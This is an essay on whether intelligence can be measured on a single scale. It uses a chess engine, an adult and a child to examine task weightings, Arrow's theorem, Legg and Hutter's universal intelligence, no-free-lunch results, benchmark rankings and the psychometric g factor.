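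Uneven ability does not rule out choosing one weighting and using it for everyone. If chess and laundry count equally, the adult scores 57.5, the engine 50 and the child 35, which is a complete ranking. The decathlon works this way. A superb sprinter who is poor at the pole vault still gets a final ranking, because officials have agreed on how to turn times and distances into points. Different scoring rules would sometimes produce a different winner.

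Even when abilities are uneven, some comparisons come out the same whatever the weights. The adult and the child are both much better at laundry than at chess, but their order never changes. Kelly's fifth step doesn't account for pairs like this one.

The example also undermines Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that if intelligence were one-dimensional, a single egregious error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would show that a system was nowhere near our level. A total score can be high despite a very low mark on one task. With chess weighted at 60%, the engine ranks first despite scoring zero for laundry. One absurd mistake is therefore a bad reason to dismiss a system, whether or not intelligence has a single scale.

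### Hidden choices in the marks

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a stronger argument when they say that the list of tasks is also a choice. Suppose the examiners replace the chess test with separate tests of openings, middlegames and endgames, and everyone gets their old chess mark in all three. If the four tests count equally, chess carries 75% of the weight, and the engine beats the adult by 75 to about 39. If the examiners instead split laundry into washing, drying and folding, with the old laundry mark for each, the engine comes last with 25. The ranking changes even though nobody's ability has changed and all the tests count equally in both cases.

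Marks can also be multiplied instead of added. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* describes a toy model in which a mind's power is the product of its social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. A mind with 10 in each has a power of 1,000, and one with 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500, so a specialist can come out ahead. But a mind with 100, 0 and 0 has a power of 0. Multiplying the marks for chess and laundry gives the adult 1,900, the child 600 and the engine 0. This ranks the engine last without setting explicit weights, but choosing to multiply already assumes that breadth matters a great deal. The ranking also depends heavily on the engine's zero for laundry. With a 7, the engine would overtake the child, and with a 20 it would overtake the adult.

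Putting chess and laundry on a common scale from 0 to 100 involves a further choice, which can affect the overall ranking. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2882. Suppose that Stockfish, rated about 3600, gets 100 for chess. If marks are proportional to ratings, Carlsen gets 80. If they are proportional to expected points against Stockfish, he gets about 3, because he would be expected to win fewer than two points in a hundred games, while a second copy of Stockfish would win fifty. Both scales place Stockfish above Carlsen at chess. But if Carlsen gets 95 for laundry, like the adult, and Stockfish gets 0, then Stockfish ranks higher overall on the first scale only if chess has more than 83% of the weight. On the second scale, about half is enough.

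Without some common scale, the ranking might be impossible. D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply Arrow's theorem to words such as "healthy" and "intelligent", which depend on several dimensions. Suppose that the marks tell us only who is better at each task, and that nothing makes a gain in chess comparable with a gain in laundry. The theorem then shows that, for three or more agents, no rule can do all of the following:

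- rank every agent, with no gaps or cycles, whatever the marks;
- put one agent above another if it is better at every task;
- compare two agents using only their own marks;
- avoid letting one task settle every comparison in which the agents differ at that task.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that words like "intelligent" are incoherent, since people use them without much trouble. They think the best responses are to accept that some dimensions can be measured and compared more fully, or to stop requiring a complete and consistent ranking. Using the marks out of 100 is an example of the first response, since it means treating a point in chess as comparable with a point in laundry. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) consider the related problem of combining dimensions measured on different types of scale, where another impossibility theorem applies.

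### Unrankable or just unclear?

If several ways of combining the marks are equally good, one could conclude that the engine and the adult are not equally intelligent, but neither is more intelligent than the other, so intelligence gives only a partial order. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards the view that it is vague which of the two is more intelligent.

One argument uses an example about health. Bill has excellent muscles and bones but a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse than his, and we imagine a long series of Suzys, each with a slightly better heart than the one before. The first is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but no one can identify the Suzy at which the change happens. "Healthier than Bill" behaves like "tall" when we line people up by height, and most philosophers treat "tall" as vague. On this view, a single scale might exist after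 all, though it would be indeterminate which one.

The two answers may not differ much in practice. In D'Ambrosio and Hedden's framework, a comparison is determinately true if it is true under every admissible way of combining the dimensions, and determinately false if false under all of them. The adult is determinately more intelligent than the child, but whether the same holds for the adult and the engine depends on which weightings are admissible. The matter is indeterminate if chess could reasonably carry anything from 1% to 70% of the weight, but the adult is determinately ahead if chess could not reasonably carry more than 30%.

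This weakens the fourth step of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument. They are right that no exact weighting is uniquely correct, but people can rank many pairs without one. People need only agree that chess counts for less than 54% of the total weight to rank the engine below the adult. That is very easy to accept when the list has a hundred varied tasks. If the adult scores 95 on the other 99 and the engine scores 0, the engine wins only if chess counts for more than all the others combined. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Pairs such as a person and a savant system are harder to rank, because each is better at a great many things.

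A purpose can narrow the range further. Someone choosing household help has good reason to give laundry most of the weight. People who worry about losing control to AI have a different purpose, and one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, uses it to argue against Kelly. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell accepts that intelligence has many sides and calls it quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. But he argues that by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless too, because chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. Russell says this would not help the chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it.

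*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, another reply to Kelly, proposes counting only the skills needed to predict and influence the world. Its author admits that we don't know very well which skills those are. A ranking by power over the world would also differ from a ranking by usefulness in the home, so a purpose gives us a reason to weight skills a certain way but doesn't make the result the measure of intelligence in general. This hardly matters for Russell's argument, because the danger he describes depends on what a machine can do to us, not on whether we call it "smarter".

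### Was chess needed?

A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can't do laundry. If it had the engine's marks, with arithmetic in place of chess, all the thresholds would be the same. The argument also applies to people. In *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, Klein (1980) imagines that Sue is better than Dick at handling numbers but worse at handling people. When both abilities matter and there is no accepted way to weigh them, he argues, "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false. It becomes true if the conversation turns to a job where only numbers matter.

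Chess provides evidence on whether success at one especially demanding task could indicate a mind's other abilities, though it adds nothing to the logical argument. Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter all regarded chess as such a task. If they had been right, chess ratings would have given a rough ranking of minds, and the choice of weights would have mattered much less. Arithmetic was never as good a candidate, because machines had been doing sums since the seventeenth century.

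Chess engines also have more uneven abilities than people do. D'Ambrosio and Hedden suggest that speakers may not mind if it is unsettled whether "intelligent" applies to someone with extremely high verbal ability and extremely poor spatial reasoning, since such people are so unlikely. The more strongly people's abilities are correlated, the less their ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. This may be why the word causes much more trouble when applied to machines than when applied to people.

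### The AI effect

Perhaps chess should carry no weight, because Deep Blue showed that playing it well does not require intelligence. Critics said at the time that the machine had won by brute force. Observers of AI call this reaction the AI effect, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* traces the distinction between narrow and general AI to a similar discomfort, which arose when the term "AI" came to cover programs for single tasks, such as playing chess or reading handwriting, that did not match what most people meant by intelligence.

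If chess gets no weight, the adult ranks first, the child second and the engine last, and the engine's unevenness no longer matters. But dropping chess needs a justification. If the reason is that machines can do it, laundry may have to be dropped too, since Sunday's robot has folded 99% of the garments in a test. Applying this rule consistently would leave only the tasks that machines had not mastered, so machines would always come last, however much they could do.

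A better reason for giving chess less weight is that skill at chess indicates other abilities in a person but not in an engine. When a person plays well, we can infer, for instance, that they can follow instructions and recognise the pieces on any board. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a related point at a workshop recorded in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). Her list of common fallacies about progress in AI included the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence is continuous with a human being's. If chess had a large weight only because it indicated other abilities, it should lose most of that weight when engines enter the ranking, and the examiners should test those abilities directly. Chess would remain on the list of tasks, which is enough to keep the engine from being dominated.

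### An engine without a body

One could also dispute the engine's zero for laundry, since it has no arms and so arguably was never tested. Chilson and Schwitzgebel sympathise with this kind of complaint. They write that concluding that a self-driving car lacks general intelligence because it fails at a chess tournament risks being as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the sea.

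Leaving the mark blank, however, makes it harder to produce a single ranking. If we compare agents only on tests both have taken, the engine outranks every human, because chess is the only test they share. Worse, such comparisons can form a circle. Suppose three machines have each taken two of three tests. The first beats the second at driving, the second beats the third at folding, and the third beats the first at chess. Each machine then ranks above one of the others and below the other, so none is at the top.

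Stockfish would score zero on a practical laundry test even with a robot arm, because it cannot interpret camera images. A person who cannot move their hands would also fail the test, but they understand the task and could tell a helper which corner of the sheet to pick up. The objection that the test measures the lack of a body rather than a lack of intelligence would be fairer for a language model, but researchers have already connected language models to robot arms, with mixed results.

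Some writers deny that we can separate the mind from the body in this way. Kelly says that "we think with our whole bodies", including the nervous system of the gut, and Mitchell considers it a fallacy that intelligence happens only in the brain. If they are right, having no body is a real difference in intelligence, and Stockfish should not be excused from the test. Otherwise, examiners could test knowledge of laundry without the handling of cloth, and Stockfish would still score zero.

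### Better at everything

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, answered Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. He argues that even if human intelligence has many dimensions, it does not follow that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He takes no position on whether it has one dimension or many.

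He points out that playing centre field in baseball takes several distinct skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Yet every centre fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at the job than he is, because they are far better at each one. In the same way, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. This possibility, called dominance, refutes the fourth step of Kelly's argument.

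A reader replied in the comments that we know pretty well what skills a centre fielder needs, and can measure them objectively, but may not know this about intelligence. The reply has some force, because a machine might be ahead on every test anyone had thought of and still be behind on one nobody had thought of. That is a reason to doubt whether a particular machine dominates us, but it doesn't show that the idea of dominance makes no sense.

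Kelly also predicts that no such machine will appear. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as specialists do. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* objects that different mental abilities in people mostly go together instead of trading off, and that many of the brain's limits come from its biology, such as its energy use and the size of the birth canal. Even if Kelly is right about trade-offs, a machine could dominate us without matching the best specialist at each task, because it would only have to do better than we do.

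Felten expects machines to overtake us in more and more dimensions over time, not at a single moment. Suppose the chess engine's successors still score 100 for chess but get better at laundry. One that scores 50 for laundry outranks the adult whenever chess carries more than 36% of the weight. For one that scores 80, the threshold is only about 16%. People who favour different weightings would disagree about when the machine overtook the adult, and none of them need be wrong.

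A machine that scored 100 for chess and 96 for laundry would end the disagreement, because it would outrank the adult at every weighting. Stretching or squeezing either scale would not change that ranking, as long as higher marks still meant better performance. The size of the machine's lead would still depend on the weights, from one point if only laundry counted to 80 points if only chess did.

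## Can a principled weighting of tasks yield one number?

Until a machine beats people at everything, ranking it against them requires deciding how much each task counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such decision is arbitrary. They would be wrong if some principle could set the weights independently of anyone's tastes. The most ambitious proposal for such a principle comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who give more weight to tasks that are simpler to describe.

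### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) reviews ten definitions of intelligence, mostly by psychologists, and condenses them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Its formula turns this into a number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
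- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. It may involve chance. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
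- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because the shortest program that prints it is almost always about as long as the string itself.

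The weights cannot all be equal, since there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter choose them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next, and an examiner would mark that wrong.

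A toy version with three environments shows how the formula works. The complexities are invented and far too small to be realistic.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Chess engine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lit button | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternate two buttons | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.8/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.275. The engine scores 1/16, or about 0.06, although it plays perfectly.

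Legg and Hutter reach a similar verdict on Deep Blue. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most in each situation. The learner takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Deep Blue ranks below this learner because it misses even trivial patterns outside chess. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one ranks higher, and one that also plans two rewards ahead ranks higher still. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, though no computer could run it.

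The rules of chess are short, so suppose that a program for the game, including an opponent, takes 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Even a perfect opponent would add little, because complexity does not depend on running time and "search every line to the end" is a short instruction. A program that simulated a towel for a household robot to fold, including the towel's friction and creases and the robot's camera images, would be much longer. If it took a megabyte, chess would outweigh laundry by a factor with over two million digits.

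The engine's advantage at chess counts for very little, because a button-pressing game that took 20 bits to describe would outweigh chess by a factor of 2^7,980. If neither machine learns while it runs, their ranking depends almost entirely on what they happen to do in such trivial games. An engine whose meaningless output kept pressing the right button would beat a robot whose output did not. The formula is therefore good at separating learners from specialists but nearly useless for comparing two specialists.

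People's ranking is also unclear. *Universal Intelligence* notes that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and raises the possibility that some machine learning algorithms might score as well as people do. Nobody can settle this by calculation, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition need not be a practical test, and suggest estimating scores by testing agents in randomly generated environments.

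### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The formula measures length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to a different machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to every program, the length of a translator between the two. This matters little when the programs are very long, but complexity appears in the formula as an exponent, so a 100-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

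In the toy example, suppose a second machine has a built-in command for chess, so chess takes 2 bits and the lit button takes 4. The learner now scores 0.8/16 + 0.6/8 = 0.125 and the engine scores 0.25, so their order is reversed even though neither has changed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how far such reversals can go in Hutter's own measure. In one of their example environments, the first action leads either to the maximum reward forever or to no reward at all. If a reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. For any version of AIXI, there is a reference machine under which its first move is the wrong one and it scores near the bottom.

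The right choice of reference machine can also put any agent that a computer could run as close to the top as one likes, even an agent that does nothing. Such a machine gives most of the weight to an environment that cuts off all rewards as soon as an agent departs from the favoured agent's behaviour. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

The same paper shows that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever after and never rewards the second's. The ranking of agents therefore depends entirely on the weights.

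One could reply that a machine built to reward idleness is contrived, and that we should use a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that the reference machine should be simple. They expected switching between simple machines to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and reported that their ranking of basic learners was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine.

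It is hard to define a "natural" machine. Markus Müller tried giving more weight to machines that others could simulate with short translators. This method needs a stable pattern of weights, and he found that none exists. One could instead require a short translator to and from some agreed machine, but the result would depend on which machine people chose, and the requirement would still be too loose. Leike and Hutter build a machine that makes AIXI follow a chosen routine until its expected reward drops below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.001, simulating the ordinary machine on this one takes only ten extra bits.

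The reply works against the most contrived examples. A programmer can see that a language with a hidden penalty for disobedience is peculiar without having a definition of peculiarity. A flexible learner could also plausibly outscore Deep Blue on every ordinary machine, because it earns something in so many simple environments. But people argue about pairs of systems that are each good at many things, and the difference between two such systems' scores may be smaller than the effect of switching from one ordinary machine to another.

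Even if everyone agreed on a machine, the principle behind the weighting would still be open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. One reason to doubt this appeal is that the razor is advice on what to believe. It may give an agent reason to expect a simple pattern, but that doesn't mean success in a simple environment should count for more than success in a complicated but common task, such as doing the laundry.

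### Counting every possible task equally

Another impartial-looking principle is to count every logically possible task equally. This can't be done with infinitely many tasks, but it can with a finite set. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 no-free-lunch theorem shows that all agents then get the same average score.

The theorem is about search. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, restate it for a finite set of options, a finite set of values, and every function f that gives each option a value. An algorithm tries one option at a time, never repeats one, and learns only the values of those it has tried. Let c(f, m, a) be the performance of algorithm a on function f after m tries, judged by the values it has found. Then for any algorithms a and b, any m, any measure c and any level of performance k:

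number of functions with c(f, m, a) = k equals number of functions with c(f, m, b) = k

Suppose each of four boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which allows 16 arrangements. Anyone who opens two boxes will find two coins in 4 of the arrangements, one coin in 8 and none in 4. No strategy for choosing boxes can change these figures, because opening one box gives no information about the others.

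Now suppose there are always two coins, in neighbouring boxes, so only three arrangements are left. With this small amount of structure, someone who opens the middle two boxes finds 4/3 coins on average, twice the 2/3 found by someone who opens the outer two.

According to Igel and Toussaint, if the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms tie only if every way of shuffling a function's values gives a function in the set. The set of neighbouring coins fails this test, because a shuffle can put the coins in the first and third boxes. Only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of the 16 arrangements pass. Realistic problems usually fail as well, because similar options tend to have similar values. For example, a gram more salt changes a soup only slightly, and randomly shuffling the values among the recipes would destroy that pattern.

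*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that treating random data as no less likely than structured data "seems absurd" for the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) regards equal weights as a tool for proving other results and agrees that the theorems do not recommend them. But he warns that knowing the world is structured is not enough to choose an algorithm, because an algorithm does well only if it suits the particular structure the world has.

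There is evidence that many real tasks share enough structure for one learner to suit them all. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) rearranged tables of data on subjects such as flight delays into images, then trained neural networks designed for photographs on them. The tables had no spatial pattern for such networks to exploit, but the networks still learned to make predictions that provably carried over to new cases. The researchers explain this by saying that real data are highly compressible and that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns.

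However, a general preference for simplicity helps only a little on its own. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) studies search problems weighted much as in the formula for universal intelligence. Some algorithms beat others under these weights, but no algorithm that a computer can run finds the best option much faster than random search. Large gains in practice must come from knowledge about the problems beyond the fact that simple ones are more likely.

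Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the theorem against the idea of general intelligence. They argue that a system which divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This argument is separate from the theorem, which does not involve energy, and they overlook that learning one task can help with another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that human brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems with the time and memory they really have. That may well be true, but that fraction could still include nearly everything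 anyone would want a mind to do.

### Arrow's theorem and benchmarks

In practice, people compare AI systems using a list of benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks), and they often have to combine rankings instead of rewards. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, have taken the same three tests.

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A | B | C |
| Laundry | B | C | A |
| Translation | C | A | B |

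If each test counts as one vote, A beats B two to one by doing better at chess and translation. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. The results form a cycle even though every system has taken every test.

Arrow's theorem, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden applied to words such as "intelligent", means that no cleverer rule can avoid trouble altogether. With three or more systems, every rule for combining rankings breaks at least one of its conditions:

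| Condition | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|
| It works for every possible pattern of results | Voting, but only when the votes form no circle |
| It gives a complete ranking without circles | Voting on each pair |
| If every test puts A above B, so does the overall ranking | Alphabetical order |
| The order of A and B depends only on how each test orders those two | Averaging the ranks |
| No single test settles every comparison in which it separates two systems | Using the chess ranking alone |

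Averaging ranks is common on leaderboards. In the example, each system has an average rank of 2, so all three tie. If C withdraws, A is first on two tests and B on one, so A moves ahead of B even though neither system's results have changed.

These problems also arise with real results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 language models, all several generations old, on tests in 57 academic subjects. It treated measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 the fastest and GPT-3.5 the briefest, and the votes formed a circle in which each model beat one of the others and lost to the other. The paper found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. When rankings were averaged instead, adding one model could reverse the order of two others in 44 subjects. In world history, Claude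 3 Opus fell from above GPT-3.5 to below it when Llama 2 was added, although Llama 2 was less accurate than every model already there.

The theorem does not apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average uses the size of each lead. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) points out that ranks, by contrast, treat a lead of 0.0001 like a lead of 1,000. Universal intelligence puts all its environments on a common scale by requiring the rewards in each to add up to at most 1. Someone still has to decide that winning a game of chess and folding a basket of towels each earn the maximum reward.

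The problem also shrinks when tests agree. Gordienko and colleagues found that voting always gave a consistent ranking when the votes came from three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when they came from one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. When there is no full ranking, they recommend checking whether one model beats all the others and, if none does, reporting a shortlist. A test on 80 other datasets produced a full ranking for 40 and a single winner for another 21.

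Adding more benchmarks does not solve the problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studied nine benchmarks for AI agents, leaving out one at a time. Its results were mostly stable, but they depended unusually heavily on CORE-Bench Hard. A benchmark on which all systems score about the same does not help rank them, however many tasks it adds.

### Weighting by economic value

A more practical principle is to weight tasks by what people pay for them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that a system with human-level intelligence should be able to do the tasks for which people get paid. Goldfeder and colleagues object that paid tasks are only a subset of all tasks, so a system that mastered them would not be truly general.

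That objection applies to any list that people could actually use. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a system's generality as its expected performance on a task drawn from a probability distribution Q, so Q sets the weight of each task. If Q follows the wage bill, a task that accounts for 2% of all wages has a weight of 2%, and the score is roughly the share of paid work that a system could do. That number would be useful to a government worried about jobs or a company deciding what to build.

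Weighting tasks by wages would give a poor measure of intelligence. Wages depend on how many people can do a job, not only on how much thought it takes. Most laundry would count for nothing, because families do it unpaid. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would count that laundry, and weighting them by how much people say they matter would give a third result.

An average also doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues note that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. An employer would supervise the two systems differently.

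Prices also respond to the machines. If an economy spends £60 million on bookkeeping and £40 million on nursing, a machine that can do all the bookkeeping but no nursing scores 60%. If competition from such machines then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90%, and people buy as much of it as before, spending on bookkeeping falls to £6 million and the score falls to 6/46, or 13%, although the machine is no less capable. Statisticians could avoid this by fixing the weights at the prices of a given year, much as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. The score would stay at 60%, but each year it would become a worse guide to what people would pay for the machine's work.

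## What does the general factor in human test scores claim?

Psychologists who study mental tests get their weights from the scores themselves, whereas anyone who weights tasks by simplicity or by wages has to choose that principle before scoring any minds. The psychologists compare results across a large group of people and give the most weight to the tests that correlate most strongly with the others. The resulting number estimates where a person stands on the general factor of intelligence, or g.

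### From correlations to a factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. He proposed that a mark in English, for example, was the sum of a general ability that every subject used, a specific ability that only English used, and some luck. On this theory, the general ability alone explained why marks in different subjects were correlated.

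A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. The correlations between mental tests are all above 0, a pattern called the positive manifold. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts their average at about 0.45 to 0.50. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance (variation in scores) that two tests share. Tests that correlate at 0.5 share 25% of their variance, and tests that correlate at 0.67 still share only 45%.

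The simplest way to extract a general factor is principal component analysis. Suppose that a group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (imagining how a shape would look when turned), and that each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. After rescaling, every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so there are 3 units of variance in all. The aim is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the variance by doubling the weights. The three tests are on an equal footing here, so each gets a weight of 1/√3. The variance of the sum is then:

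⅓ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.5) = 2

The three 1s are the tests' own variances, and the six halves come from the three correlations, each counted twice. The first component therefore accounts for two thirds of the total variance. The other third belongs to components that contrast tests, such as being better with words than with numbers. If n tests all correlate at r, the first component's share is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Ten tests that correlate at 0.5 would give 55%, and ten unrelated tests would give 10%.

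Factor analysis in the strict sense is meant to leave out what is specific to each test. It gives each test a loading, which is the test's correlation with the factor. The loadings are chosen so that the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. In the example, each loading is √0.5, or about 0.71, and the factor explains half the variance instead of two thirds.

In real batteries of human tests, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), which then applies the method to AI benchmarks. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi says g accounts for a quarter to two thirds, and typically a third. Some of the gap may come from the difference between components and factors.

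Spearman's original theory, that g explains every correlation between test scores, turned out to be wrong. If it were right, then among people with the same g, those with better vocabularies would be no better than the others at reading. Larger and more varied sets of tests showed correlations that g did not explain. Shalizi thinks that Spearman's first data fitted the theory well enough. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees, writing in Cato Unbound (2007) that a single dimension failed to explain the correlations from the beginning.

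Psychologists responded by arranging abilities in a hierarchy. John Carroll's 1993 version, based on a survey of hundreds of data sets, has narrow abilities such as memory span at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) in the middle, and g at the top. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a defence of g by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, describes Carroll's analysis of a battery of 29 tests. The correlations ranged from 0.05, between remembering words and recognising incomplete pictures, to 0.73, between two tests of mathematics. Carroll fitted g and nine narrower factors to these results, and g accounted for 59% of the variance that the factors explained.

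So even people who accept g do not usually think that one number describes a mind completely. No one can calculate a person's g exactly, either. In Spearman's theory, a person's scores on three tests depend on four unknown quantities, g and three specific abilities. High marks on all three could come from a high g, or from an average g and three high specific abilities. In the example above, adding up the scores would give an estimate that correlates with g at about 0.87, and more tests would improve the estimate.

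### Why a chess engine is not a counterexample

Psychometricians argue that g describes how people differ from one another, so a chess program like Stockfish is not evidence against it. Yudkowsky likewise distinguishes g from general intelligence.

Suppose a researcher mistakenly added a chess engine to a sample of 1,000 people in which chess skill and vocabulary correlated at 0.24. If the engine scored four standard deviations above the average at chess and three below it at vocabulary, the correlation would fall to 0.23. (A standard deviation is the usual unit of spread; on an IQ test it is 15 points.) To challenge the positive manifold, someone would need to find mental tests on which people's scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated in a large and varied sample.

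The answer has a price. Because g only compares people, nobody can use it to rank Stockfish below a person either.

Even within a single person, some abilities seem to vary together. Gignac and Szodorai describe an experiment by Florian Schmiedek and colleagues, in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for recent events tended to be better too. These correlations were weaker than correlations across people, and the tests covered only memory and speed. The correlations are some evidence that abilities have a common basis inside each person, though day-to-day differences in sleep could also produce them.

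This research rarely tests everyday physical competence. Almost every healthy adult can clear a table, so a test of it would reveal few differences between people, and without differences there can be no correlations. Suppose that 99% of people pass such a test and 50% solve a certain puzzle. Even if everyone who failed the table test also failed the puzzle, the two results would correlate at only 0.10. Test designers therefore have good reason to leave such tasks out, so a battery that measures people well can omit what is hardest for household robots.

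Tests of movement on which people's scores differ are weakly related to mental performance. *Associations Between Motor Competence and Executive Functions in Children and Adolescents*, which pools 37 studies, reports a correlation of 0.18 between motor skills and executive functions, the mental processes that control attention and behaviour. A correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variance. The correlation was about 0.15 each for balance, running and ball skills, and 0.25 for tests of overall motor competence. The 0.18 figure does not describe how movement in general relates to g, because executive functions are not the same as g and some laboratory tests of coordination are much more closely related to g. Because the correlations are positive, adding physical skills of this kind to a battery would weaken the positive manifold without destroying it.

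### Chess skill and mental ability in people

Good chess players score only somewhat higher than weak ones on mental tests, which suggests that chess doesn't require a great deal of general intelligence. *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. The average correlation between mental ability and chess skill was 0.24, so mental ability accounted for about 6% of the variance in skill. A player two standard deviations above average at chess would be expected to score only about 7 IQ points higher than the average player.

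The relation varied little between broad abilities, from 0.22 for knowledge to 0.25 for short-term memory. It varied more with the content of the tests:

| Content of the mental test | Correlation with chess skill |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35 |
| Words | 0.19 |
| Shapes and space | 0.13 |

Spatial ability comes last, which is surprising for a game that seems to consist of picturing pieces on a board. For full IQ tests, the average correlation was only 0.10, which was not clearly different from zero. But that average comes from only six results, and it is low largely because of one group of elite young players in which the more intelligent players tended to be weaker. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24.

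Fluid reasoning correlated more strongly with chess skill in children (0.32) than in adults (0.11), and in players without an official rating (0.32) than in those with one (0.14). Experience may gradually take the place of reasoning, but the data can't separate the effects of age and skill, because every adult sample consisted of rated players and most of the children were unrated. Rated players also vary less in skill than chess players as a whole, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. For the same reason, height would poorly predict success among professional basketball players, even though being tall helped them become professionals.

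Comparing players with non-players avoids some of this problem. According to *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, chess players' overall mental ability is half a standard deviation higher than non-players'. That means the average player would outscore about 69% of non-players. Clever people may be more likely to take up chess, so this difference does not show that chess makes people cleverer.

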